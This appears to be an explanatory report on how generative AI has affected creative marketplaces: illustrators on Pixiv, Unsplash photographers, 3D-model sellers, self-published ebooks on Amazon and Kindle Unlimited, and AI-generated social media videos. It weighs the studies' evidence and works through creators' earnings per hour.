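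Fewer than 0.5 per cent of these established creators used AI for most of their later posts, and newcomers made about 90 per cent of the AI-generated content. An illustrator who arrived after the launch and mainly used AI posted 15.3 pictures in an average month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

Established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent compared with comic artists' uploads, or by 11.3 per cent counting only posts made without AI. Because comic artists are the comparison group, these figures don't measure how much their own uploads changed. If AI discouraged some comic artists too, illustrators' uploads fell by more than estimated. If some illustrators' followers turned to comics instead, the loss of attention described below is partly a gain for comics.

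Illustrators with the most at stake cut back most. Those who linked to a commercial site in more than half of their posts reduced their uploads by 14.3 per cent, and the others by 9.4 per cent. The most prolific 1 per cent, who had been posting about 12 or more pictures a month, cut back by about 15 per cent, while the least prolific half posted 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced illustrators may have used AI for sketches or details without declaring it, but they call this speculative. They also note that earlier studies, which found falls of 21 to 38 per cent, covered mainly successful creators. The fall may not carry over to other kinds of work, because research on authors' output in the book market had a contrary result.

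Viewers' attention fell much more than uploads did. Pixiv users bookmark pictures to add them to a personal collection, and the date of each bookmark is public. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5 and 32.4 per cent compared with comics, depending on the method of calculation. An illustrator who posts 10 per cent less and gets 30 per cent fewer bookmarks per post gets 37 per cent fewer bookmarks in total.

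A fall of this size might have stopped many more illustrators if they drew only for attention or the money it brings. But only 2.3 per cent of them were commercial by Kim and colleagues' definition, and the median illustrator posted once a month. Many probably draw because they like it, so a lower return on each picture disappoints them but gives them little reason to stop.

AI pictures also got a lot of attention relative to the work they took. In their first few months, AI-generated illustrations by established creators received about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for illustrations made without AI. This ratio of 0.84 is about twice the 0.4 assumed in the earlier example of ten creators sharing a pool. Newcomers without followers probably did worse.

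### Was competition the cause?

Illustrators might have uploaded less after the launch because they were angry or discouraged, so the drop alone doesn't prove that AI pictures took anyone's audience. To test for competition, Kim and colleagues used the fact that most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing games and series, and that AI users favored some of these far more than others. Each month, AI users posted more than half as many pictures of the video game Genshin Impact as all users had posted monthly before the launch, but they posted almost none for some series.

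If competition from AI pictures matters, it should hurt illustrators more when they draw the characters AI users like, and these illustrators clearly did lose more bookmarks. A series with half as many AI pictures as it previously had illustrations lost about a further 45 per cent of its bookmarks per post, compared with a series that had no AI pictures. A link this strong would almost never arise by chance.

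For uploads, the same comparison gives a further fall of only about 7 per cent, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about one time in 13. The evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this loss of attention led people to post less. AI users also chose the series, rather than being assigned them at random, and may have chosen those where illustrations were about to lose viewers for other reasons.

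The most exposed illustrators adapted a little. One group was the 15 per cent who had relied most on the tags that AI users later favoured, such as "black hair", which help people find pictures. Those tags had made up about a fifth of all the tags they used, and they cut that share by around 2 percentage points. Illustrators whose usual series attracted the most AI pictures began to draw characters from slightly more series, perhaps to avoid losing their whole audience if AI pictures crowded one of them.

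Kim and colleagues couldn't see who subscribed to an illustrator or what they paid, so none of this measures income. Bookmarks matter to illustrators who sell subscriptions because fans have to find the work before they pay for more of it. But income could fall by less than bookmarks if loyal subscribers stay while casual viewers leave. The data also end six months after the launch, before Pixiv restricted large-scale AI uploads in May 2023.

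### Withdrawal over AI training

Most pictures on the stock site Unsplash are free to use, so its photographers had no sales to lose, but they had a different reason to stop contributing. In August 2020 Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature photographs for commercial use, including AI training. Image generators good enough to compete with photographers were about two years away.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared contributors whose photographs were in the release with those whose photographs weren't. More of the first group left the site, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 per cent fewer pictures a month. The effect was greater among more successful photographers and those with professional equipment. Contributors with several photographs in the release cut back almost twice as much as those with one.

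The photographers who stopped uploading to Unsplash were as active on Instagram as before, which suggests that they hadn't given up photography. A fall in uploads to one site can therefore greatly overstate the fall in creative work, and the same caution applies to Pixiv and the stock-image site.

The photographers may have had financial motives as well as a wish to protest. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* notes that the researchers never asked them why they acted. It also reports that those in the release were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that forbids AI training on its pictures, and that their uploads fell further after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. Some may have objected on principle. Others may have feared that AI trained on their work would reduce their future income, and payment for training data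 might have kept them on the site.

The full effect may be larger than this comparison shows, because Unsplash made its whole collection available for non-commercial research at the same time, which gave photographers in the comparison group some reason to object as well. The release included only pictures chosen by Unsplash's editors, so the result describes fairly accomplished photographers.

Withdrawal of this kind may also explain part of the fall in human-made uploads on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied. These uploads fell by about 14 per cent in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. Artists can't have lost many sales to AI images by then, so they must have been reacting to what they expected or to the decision itself.

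NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) introduces research by Huang, Fu and Ghose on how creators react to a platform's stance on AI. According to Peukert and colleagues' summary of an early version, creators on the Asian art site Lofter became less active after it introduced AI tools. When another site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned such tools, creators who stayed became more active, but those with copyright concerns became less active. If competition were the only problem, the ban should have encouraged both groups.

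### 3D models that seldom sell

Buyers have been much less keen on AI-generated 3D models, the digital objects that people use in games, films and architectural drawings or send to a 3D printer. CGTrader, a marketplace with more than two million 3D models, began admitting AI-generated ones around mid-2025, according to Rogelberg's *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (2026). CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that from June 2025 to May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6 per cent of uploads, 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue.

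In CGTrader's survey of buyers, 20 per cent had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7 per cent used them only after heavy editing, and 5 per cent said they worked well. Most of the rest presumably hadn't tried any. CGTrader earns most of its money from human-made models, so it has a reason to reassure the people who make them. But it also has an interest in AI, since 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market, But Almost No One Is Buying* reports that it has a partnership with the Chinese company Tencent on AI tools for designers.

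The contrast with stock images probably comes largely from what the buyer needs. A stock picture only has to look right, which the customer can check before paying, but a 3D model also has to work. A 3D printer can't use a shape with a hole in its surface, and an animator can't easily bend a figure with messy geometry. AI can produce a good-looking object in a minute, but most of the work of making it usable remains.

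The gap is narrowing, however. Over the year, AI models rose from about 1 to 3.5 per cent of purchases and from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent of uploads, so purchases per AI upload roughly doubled relative to the site average.

Sellers in general had a poor year. CGTrader reports that listings grew by 18.5 per cent and sales by 5.1 per cent, while average prices fell by 9.7 per cent. If those are the prices of models sold, rather than of all models listed, total revenue fell by about 5 per cent and revenue per listing by about 20 per cent. This dilution fits CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026), which describes complaints from artists on CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid. It is unclear how much of the dilution is due to AI, because most uploads were still human-made and there is no comparison group.

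### Return per hour when most pieces earn nothing

On CGTrader, the average AI-generated upload brought in about a nineteenth as much revenue as the average human-made one. But it may have taken less than a nineteenth of the time to make, in which case it brought in more per hour of work.

Most human-made models don't sell either. According to CGTrader, 18.4 per cent of models with realistic surface materials ever sell, compared with 13.2 per cent of those without. Suppose a handmade model takes 20 hours, has a 15 per cent chance of selling, and earns $1,000 over the years if it does. An AI model takes an hour, including the listing, has a 2 per cent chance of selling, and earns $400 if it does. These amounts are invented, but the ratios between them are close to CGTrader's.

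| | Handmade model | AI-generated model |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 20 | 1 |
| Chance of any sale | 15% | 2% |
| Earnings if it sells | $1,000 | $400 |
| Expected payment | $150 | $8 |
| Return per hour | $7.50 | $8 |

So the AI-generated model, which almost nobody wants, pays slightly better per hour, and making such models is also the safer use of a week. Someone who makes 40 of them in 40 hours has about a 55 per cent chance of selling at least one, while someone who makes two models by hand has a 28 per cent chance. These figures assume that each model's chance of selling is independent of the others. But 40 versions of the same dragon will mostly succeed or fail together, and if one does sell, the other 39 are its closest competitors.

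The hourly return depends on the job taking one hour. If checking the model, making preview images and writing the listing bring the total to two hours, the return drops to $4 an hour. If the maker uploads whatever the generator produces and finishes in 15 minutes, it rises to $32, at least until the site or its buyers learn to ignore that person's work. A marketplace can therefore attract a great many AI-generated models even if they hardly sell.

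The one-nineteenth figure may also be too low. CGTrader doesn't say whether its revenue includes sales of models uploaded in earlier years, nearly all of which people made without AI. If half the revenue came from those models, a new AI upload would have earned about a tenth as much as a new human-made one. In the example, the AI model would then earn about $16 an hour.

More careful work can pay too. On CGTrader's quality scale, a model rated 9 earns about seven times as much as one rated 5, and models rated 7 to 9 bring in 65.4 per cent of revenue outside 3D printing. A designer who could reliably make 9s instead of 5s would earn more per hour if each model took less than seven times as long. Some of the gap in earnings may come from better placement, though. CGTrader's chief executive told 404 Media that the site favours models with strong sales and good buyer ratings in what it shows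 people.

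## Evidence from the market for books

Someone buying an ebook sees only a cover, a description and a few sample pages before paying, so hasty work is harder to spot than in a stock picture. Two large studies of Amazon measured what happened after language models made books quick to write, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that readers gained a little and that established authors released more books than before. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, conclude that self-published novels, including those written without AI, now earn less per title.

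### Nearly three times as many new ebooks

Amazon doesn't publish a count of new books, so Reimers and Waldfogel built one from its advanced search page. For each month from 2020 to 2025, they searched for new English-language ebooks in 30 categories and recorded the number of results the site reported, about 10 million in total. Monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, when they passed 300,000. Releases were already growing before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts them at 80,000 to 100,000 a month until mid-2021 and about 120,000 by late 2022.

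Amazon told the New York Times that its internal figures did not show a tripling, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData. Other records are mixed. The number of new books with an ISBN, the standard identification number, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, but many self-published ebooks don't have an ISBN. In 2025, the number of self-published titles with an ISBN rose by 39 per cent, to more than 3.5 million.

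To find out how many of the new books involved AI, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram, an AI detector. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram judged its preview fully human. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third, and the last gives their estimate of how much the AI books added to the consumer surplus from that year's releases.

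| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | New ebooks without AI text | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0 | 1.29 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

AI books account for about nine tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025, while the number of books without AI text changed fairly little. The match between the growth and the number of AI books also suggests that the detector was roughly accurate. If it had been flagging human writing at random, it would have flagged many books from before 2023, but it flagged almost none.

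Non-fiction attracted the most AI, although Reimers and Waldfogel had expected romance to. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew about ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and outdoors, fivefold in self-help and threefold in romance. They fell slightly in education and teaching.

### How many readers the AI books found

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings, which is a fair guide to sales. In an older set of ebooks with known sales, the correlation between ratings and sales reached 0.6 about seven months after release. They also adjusted each count to estimate how many ratings the book would have six years after release.

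On this measure, AI books drew about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. Their average score was 0.2 stars lower out of five. If ratings track sales and prices are equal, an AI book sells about 39 per cent as many copies, so it earns more per hour if it takes less than 39 per cent as long to make. AI books in the sample cost about half as much on average, partly because they were different kinds of book. At half the price, an AI book would have to take less than about a fifth as long, which is still easy with a tool that drafts a book in an hour.

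Much of the gap in the number of ratings between AI books and other books comes from who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrow categories, such as economics, world history and "women sleuths". More than 40 per cent of the 2023–2025 books by authors who had published nothing before 2023 contained AI text, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors. Less successful returning authors used AI more than successful ones did. In these categories, AI books released in 2025 had 78 per cent fewer ratings than other books, and 29 per cent fewer than other books by the same author.

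So an established author who turns to AI probably loses far fewer readers per book than the overall gap suggests. Even the 29 per cent may not be due to AI, since authors may write the books they care about most themselves and use AI for lesser projects.

The overall gap in these categories narrowed from 89 per cent in 2023 to 78 per cent in 2025. The same-author gap fell from 35 to 29 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this fall to better models, which is plausible. The overall gap would also narrow if authors with more ability took up AI.

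The estimate of consumer surplus compares the value to readers of all the new books in a year with the value of only those without AI text. In 2025, books with AI text added an estimated 7.2 per cent. With other assumptions about how readily readers swap one new book for another, the figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent. The estimate covers only that year's releases, so the gain is a smaller share of the value readers get from all books on sale. It also treats a purchase as a sign of value, so a reader who bought a travel guide, found it useless and gave it one star counts as having benefited.

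Most of the improvement was in the middle of the market, with more decent books to choose from but no more outstanding ones. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new books each month did about as well as before. Lower-ranked books drew more readers than earlier books at the same rank.

The figures here come from the May 2026 version of the paper. In their later revision, Reimers and Waldfogel reach the same main conclusions.

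### Established authors kept publishing

AI competition seems to have led some illustrators and stock photographers to upload less. To see whether it had the same effect on authors, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in the eight narrow categories between 2008 and 2025. They tracked the output of authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, allowing for how output usually changes over a career.

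These authors' output was steady until mid-2023 and rose from 2024 onwards. The latest revision adds that their output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the increase came from books that contained some. On this evidence, AI has not reduced the number of human-written books in these categories. But a count of books doesn't measure what the authors earned or how long they spent on each one.

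### What a self-published novel earns

Chakrabarty and colleagues used sales figures from one of the five biggest publishers. They drew a random sample of genre fiction (about 60 per cent of it romance) self-published between January 2023 and March 2026, and tracked daily sales until the end of June 2026. They left out books that never ranked above about 1.5 millionth in Amazon's sales ranking, so all 14,419 books in the study had sold at least a little.

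They also ran the full text of every book through Pangram, chapter by chapter. The detector divides a text into short passages and labels each one. They classed a book as having no AI text if no passages were flagged, light AI text if up to 25 per cent were flagged, and substantial AI text if more than that were. None of the books included a statement about whether they contained AI writing.

The table covers each book's launch window, meaning any advance orders plus about the first 90 days on sale. The last column is the share of revenue divided by the share of books.

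| AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Revenue per book (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.57 |

A novel with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much as one with none. If it took less than half as long to write, it paid better per hour. Raising the dividing line from 25 to 50 per cent changes the result little. The AI-heavy group then shrinks to 15 per cent of books and 7.1 per cent of revenue.

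Some AI-heavy novels sold very well. Customers spent $643,000 on the top one, which sold 80,431 copies in its first year, and $1.7 million on eight titles by the most successful author name, both before Amazon's cut. That author averaged more than $200,000 a title, so the money came from a few popular books rather than from publishing a large number of them. The share of sales going to books with substantial AI text also rose, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

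The best-selling AI-heavy novels are not especially original. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge copy of the web. Such phrases made up 45 per cent of the text of the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 38 per cent of the top 50 without AI text, and 19 per cent of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, those with more of these phrases earned more. These matches don't prove that any phrase was copied from a particular book, and readers of genre fiction often want something familiar.

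### Has revenue per book fallen?

The study's most widely quoted figures compare the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The total number of books released grew 38.3-fold, the number selling in a quarter 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue 8.9-fold. These multiples are easy to misread, and Holloway's news summary for self-published authors, *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, gives the growth in titles as "almost 20 percent".

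They also exaggerate AI's effect, because the sample contains nothing published before January 2023. The total is cumulative and starts with one quarter's books, so it would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. The actual figure is about three times that, so quarterly releases over the whole period averaged about three times the first quarter's.

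The apparent fall in revenue per book has the same problem. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $100 in its first quarter and $25 in every later one. In the first quarter, average revenue per book is $100. By the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are on sale and earn $40,000 between them, or about $31 each. The average has dropped only because most of the books are now old, and a new novel still earns as much as before. In the study, average revenue per selling book fell by a little over half, and ageing alone could produce a fall of that size.

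Comparing launch windows avoids this, because books from 2023 and 2025 are measured over the same length of time on sale. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the average revenue of books that had sold at least one copy fell in six of the eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven. The drop therefore can't come only from a mass of poorly selling AI books pulling down the average.

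The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 per cent. AI text had reached this genre last and spread least there, so the pattern is what one would expect if AI competition were the cause. But this is one genre, and a rise in fantasy's popularity would have the same effect. The timing also fits imperfectly, because revenue per book rose in 2024 for all three groups before falling in 2025, although the share of AI books grew throughout.

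Chakrabarty and colleagues also show that books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI-heavy releases, and about 63 per cent in those with the most. Part of this difference arises simply because AI-heavy books will take more of the top places when they are a larger share of the books on sale, even if every other author earns as much as before.

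### Other possible causes

Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons "associational", and several things besides AI competition could have lowered the average earnings of books written without AI. For example, if a larger share of the people writing without AI were beginners in 2025 than in 2023, their books would earn less on average even if no author had lost readers. Following the same authors over time would show whether their own earnings fell.

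Readers may also have moved from buying books to borrowing them through Kindle Unlimited. The sales data don't separate the two, and the researchers calculated revenue by multiplying units by the book's price. A novelist paid mostly for pages read could have earned more or less than that figure suggests.

Individual authors have reported losses. Holloway mentions Jess Michaels, a self-published romance novelist whose sales dropped steeply as ChatGPT improved. An author can't tell from falling sales whether readers went to AI books, to other human authors or to something other than reading.

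Errors in AI detection could also affect these results. Tests on more than 560,000 texts found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human writing and missed 0.14 per cent of AI writing. Even these low error rates matter because one flagged passage is enough to move a book out of the "no AI" group. If a novel has 200 passages and each has a 0.04 per cent chance of a false flag, about 8 per cent of entirely human novels would end up in the "light AI" group. They would almost never reach the "substantial" group, which would take more than 50 false flags, so the comparison between the top and bottom rows of the table is fairly safe.

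Other detectors can be much less stable. The Week's *When bots write books* describes a novelist whose manuscript Originality.ai rated as certainly AI, then as entirely human after he deleted a few sentences.

Missed AI text is the bigger problem for the finding about falling revenue. Suppose that by 2025 a tenth of the "no AI" books were AI books that the detector had missed, and that these earned half as much as the rest. The average for the group would be 5 per cent lower, even though authors who wrote without AI earned as much as before. Reimers and Waldfogel can also miss AI text, because an author might write the opening without AI and generate the rest. Neither study measures effort, so a novel that someone drafted with AI and then rewrote for three months may be flagged just like one that nobody read before publication.

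### Dilution in Kindle Unlimited

Dilution should be easiest to see in Kindle Unlimited, which divides a fund among authors by pages read. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres where many books are in the subscription with genres where fewer are. Books without AI text had a larger share of revenue than AI-heavy books in both groups, but where Kindle Unlimited was common, their lead was 8.4 percentage points smaller for revenue and 8.5 points smaller for sales.

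This allows for differences in the number of AI books and in the month of release, but it is based on only a handful of genres. The researchers don't claim that the subscription caused the difference. Readers of genres that rely on it tend to read a lot of books, and such readers might be more willing to try an unknown author even without a subscription.

According to Written Word Media's figures, the average rate per page in the United States fell by only 4 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from 0.446 cents in the first half of 2022 to 0.428 cents in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, the fund grew by 35 per cent. Dividing the fund by the rate suggests that subscribers read about 40 per cent more pages, but this estimate is rough because the fund is worldwide and the rate is American.

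Authors may have faced dilution despite the steady rate, because Amazon can keep the rate near 0.4 cents by adding money as total reading grows, even if each book loses readers. The number of new ebooks released each year rose by 139 per cent between 2022 and 2025. How many of these joined Kindle Unlimited is unknown, but if the number of books in the subscription grew by more than 40 per cent, the average book lost readers.

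For example, a novel with 10,000 pages read a month earned about $45 at the 2022 rate. If it now gets 7,000, it earns about $30. At the 2022 rate, those 7,000 pages would have earned $31, so nearly all the loss comes from the drop in pages read. An author who watches only the monthly rate will miss this loss.

The total paid to authors has kept growing since, but slowly. Amazon's *Ways to Promote Your Book* reported $63.3 million in total author earnings for July 2025 from KDP Select, the programme through which self-published ebooks enter the subscription. For June 2026, Amazon reported $67.0 million, 6 per cent more.

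### More books, less pay for each

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel count ebooks of all kinds, including those that hardly anybody buys, and estimate how much readers benefit from them. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure revenue per title among self-published novels that sell.

Suppose an author used to release four novels a year that earned $1,000 each, and now releases five that earn $800 each. The author's output, which the first study measures, has risen by 25 per cent, and revenue per book, which the second measures, has fallen by 20 per cent. Total income is $4,000 in both years. If each novel takes as long to write as before, the author is doing 25 per cent more work for the same money. If AI has halved the time each one takes, the author's pay per hour has risen by 60 per cent.

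Readers can also gain while authors lose. Someone who buys an adequate $4 romance instead of a good $6 one may be better off, but the author of the $6 book loses a sale. Reimers and Waldfogel assume some loss of this kind when they estimate the benefit to readers, because their model treats new books as partial substitutes. Their results for 2025 imply that AI books drew about 12 per cent of the readers of that year's new books. The new books without AI text had about 5 per cent fewer readers than they would have had without the AI books, or 3 to 9 per cent under the alternative assumptions.

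The model implies this 5 per cent loss of readers, but nobody observed it directly. The loss is far smaller than the collapse that some authors describe, though an average over millions of titles could hide much larger losses in romance or thrillers. It is also compatible with a fall in revenue per novel in most genres, though some of that fall probably has other causes.

### Earning from volume

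Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names for up to a year after their first book with substantial AI text, and found that 38 per cent raised their output. More than half (439) released no more books of that kind in that time. Of the 385 that did, 287 published more books a month than before, but that share overstates AI's effect because the 385 exclude anyone who stopped publishing altogether.

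The best-known of the prolific authors is a romance novelist in South Africa who goes by Coral Hart. Before she used AI, she published 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names and worked as a ghostwriter. In February 2025 she began using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Futurism, summarising her interview with the New York Times, reports that she produced more than 200 novels that year under 21 pen names and that, although none was a big hit, they sold about 50,000 copies in all, for a six-figure sum.

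Hart's 200 books sold about 250 copies each. If "six figures" means $100,000, the lowest it could be, each book earned $500. A publisher would regard a novel with those sales as a failure, and few people would spend six months writing one for $500, but 200 such books make a good income. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* quotes Hart asking who will win the race if she can generate a book in a day and another writer needs six months.

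Nobody has published how many hours she works. During the interview, one of her programs generated a novel in about 45 minutes, but she also has to plan each book, check it, get a cover and write the listing. The table shows what $100,000 from 200 books would come to per hour, before costs.

| Hours of work per book | Hours for 200 books | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 150 | $667 |
| 2 | 400 | $250 |
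| 5 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 10 | 2,000 | $50 |

A full-time year is roughly 2,000 hours, so she earned at least $50 an hour before costs, unless she worked much longer than that or had help. An author who writes 11 novels a year full time spends about 180 hours on each, so each novel would have to earn about $9,100 to match that rate.

But self-published authors often pay for advertising, and if Hart spent $60,000 on it, the bottom row of the table would fall to $20 an hour. Without her earnings from writing by hand, it is also unclear whether AI raised her hourly pay at all. Hart reported the sales figures herself, and Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* points out that she sells courses on writing with AI, so she has a reason to make it sound profitable.

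Her results may not carry over to beginners, either. She told PublishDrive that she had written 90 books "the long way" before she started using Claude, so she knew what romance readers expect. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes a less encouraging case, Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. He tries to add ten a week, which Krass says is the most Amazon allows. Some have never sold a copy.

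Publishing quickly may also help authors reach readers. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, Hart believes that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish a new book at least once a month. She also knows of authors who employed more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up. If she is right, one person with an AI subscription can now gain an advantage that used to require hiring ghostwriters.

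Secrecy also seems to help these books sell. Hart doesn't tell readers that her current pen names use AI. Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them, says in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* that such a book "sells just fine" if the author hides the AI. Hiding it is riskier for an author with a publisher than for one with 21 pen names, who can lose one and carry on with the other 20. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use.

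Pen names also hide how much of this output comes from a few people. Chakrabarty and colleagues could only count names, so they would count Hart as 21 authors with about ten books each, roughly the number she used to write by hand in a year. The same problem affects Reimers and Waldfogel's comparison of new and established authors, since a veteran who starts using AI under a new name looks like a beginner. Some of the growth they attribute to newcomers may therefore come from experienced writers.

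Entangled Text reports that by November 2026 Hart had told the Guardian that her total since 2025 was 370 novels. At most 170 of those were from 2026, so she seems to have published at about the same pace as in her first year with AI, or slightly more slowly, even though the models had become much faster and better.

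## What reporting and platform figures show about video, social media and music

An ebook earns money only when somebody buys or reads it, but a Facebook post can earn money from people who glance at it and tap "like". Strange AI-generated pictures spread widely on Facebook in 2024. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) traced them to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, whom Facebook was paying. They had learned the work from YouTube videos and from guides sold on Telegram.

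### Payment for likes on Facebook

In one of these lessons, a Hindi-speaking instructor, Gyan Abhishek, scrolled through a Facebook page with 112,000 followers that posted almost nothing but AI-generated pictures of disasters and starving people. One picture, of a man being eaten by insects, had drawn 700 likes in two to four hours. Abhishek told viewers that Facebook's "performance bonus" paid $100 for 1,000 likes and that this picture must already have earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70. He was guessing at the income of somebody else's page, and much of the advice in this business seems to rest on similar guesses.

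Even $70 would be very good money for a picture that takes a few minutes to make. But the page's hourly earnings depend on how many other pictures it posted and how many of those failed, which nobody outside the page knows.

Abhishek also pointed to a page of AI-generated houses shaped like roosters and mushrooms. Its visitors came mainly from the United States, he said, and American views pay more. This helps to explain where the creators live, because the value of a view depends on the viewer's country, but creators weigh their earnings against local wages. If a picture brings in $5 for an hour's work, it is worth making for someone whose alternative pays $3 an hour, but not for someone who could earn $14 an hour in a shop.

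Meta has since merged the performance bonus with its advertising schemes for creators into a single programme. It doesn't publish the formula, so outsiders can't tell how much 1,000 likes earn today. Meta's recent shift towards watch time probably favours video, because people look at a picture for only a second or two. In 2025, a Meta spokesperson quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, said the company encourages creators to make "high-quality content" with AI tools and acts against those who drive traffic with inauthentic engagement, whether or not they use AI. A picture that took little work is therefore acceptable under this policy if real people like it.

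Some creators don't need payments from Facebook. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, describe the spam networks behind many of the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures, which blended Jesus with shrimp and spread across Facebook in 2024. The networks first built engagement, then sent people to scam sites or pages full of advertisements. This income doesn't appear in any platform's payment figures.

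### A student's best month

Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, gave the American broadcaster NPR enough detail to work out his hourly pay. His YouTube channel shows the misadventures of a cartoon kitten and its muscular father. According to MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, he makes one or two clips a day and spends one or two hours on each. He uses ChatGPT to draw the characters and KlingAI, another AI tool, to animate them, then edits the result. In May 2025, his best month, he made $9,000.

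In May, Garilao would have made between 31 and 62 kitten videos and worked between 31 and 124 hours. The $9,000 he earned therefore came to between $73 and $290 an hour, before the cost of his AI subscriptions. He said that $9,000 was more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he could expect after graduating. Over a 2,000-hour year, that job would pay less than $4.50 an hour, so the videos paid at least 16 times as much.

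May was unusual because he had added characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular set of AI-generated memes. Some of the money probably also came from clips he had made in earlier months. But even if an ordinary month brought in a tenth as much for the same work, he would still earn between $7 and $29 an hour.

Critics told NPR that videos like Garilao's exist purely to attract engagement. He said he made them mostly for entertainment and thinks up stories by sitting until something strikes him as funny.

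Similar sums are smaller relative to wages in richer countries. FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* quotes a Washington Post report on a creator in Arizona who had a hit with an AI-generated video of a kangaroo at an airport and said he made $15,000 in commissions in three months. That is $5,000 a month, roughly what a typical full-time worker in the United States earns, but more than six months' pay in the job Garilao expected. The report also mentions a 20-year-old in Florida who was taking a break from college to concentrate on her AI video accounts. We can't work out what either creator earned per hour without knowing how many hours they worked.

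Experienced professionals have also sped up. *After One-Click Video* (2026) comes from a team that has made short videos for more than ten years. A five-minute science video with animated graphics used to take them five days. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, people began asking the model to write a program that draws every frame. The team now makes three to five videos a day, and its lead author checks each one.

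That is 15 to 25 times as many videos. If each video used to bring in $1,000, or $200 per day of work, the team could now earn the same daily amount from three videos that made $67 each or five that made $40 each. These amounts are invented, but they show how far each video's audience could shrink before the faster method paid worse. The team might still make good videos at this speed, but making five in an eight-hour day would leave 96 minutes per video to choose a subject, make the video and check the science.

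### Producing to a formula

Jiaru Tang, Patrik Wikström and two colleagues studied how people produce AI-generated content in bulk. They did ethnographic research in China between 2023 and 2025, learning directly from creators how they worked. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from the ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre involved, calls this access rare because such creators usually hide their identities and working arrangements.

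Some of the creators reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month (about US$1,750 to US$4,600). A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. If both figures applied to the same person, each video would earn about US$8 to US$21. The researchers learned far more about this hidden group than any platform's data could show, but the earnings are self-reported, and people who had tried this and given up were probably harder to find.

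The creators start with a video that has already gone viral and work out a formula for making more like it. They test a few examples, produce the format in bulk if it does well, and quickly abandon it if it doesn't. They can treat each clip as an experiment because they lose so little if it fails.

Testing formats can raise a creator's earnings more than working faster. Suppose a creator has time for 50 clips and ten ideas for formats, one of which will earn $50 a clip while the rest earn $1. Making five clips in each format earns $295. Making one in each, then using the best earner for the remaining 40, earns $2,059 if viewers don't get bored of it.

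One successful format was the "pet dance motorcycle" video, in which animals do the "motorbike dance". Tang and Wikström (2024), in *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’*, found hundreds of these on TikTok, all animated from the same AI template. Some accounts posted dozens a day, and many of the videos drew tens of millions of views.

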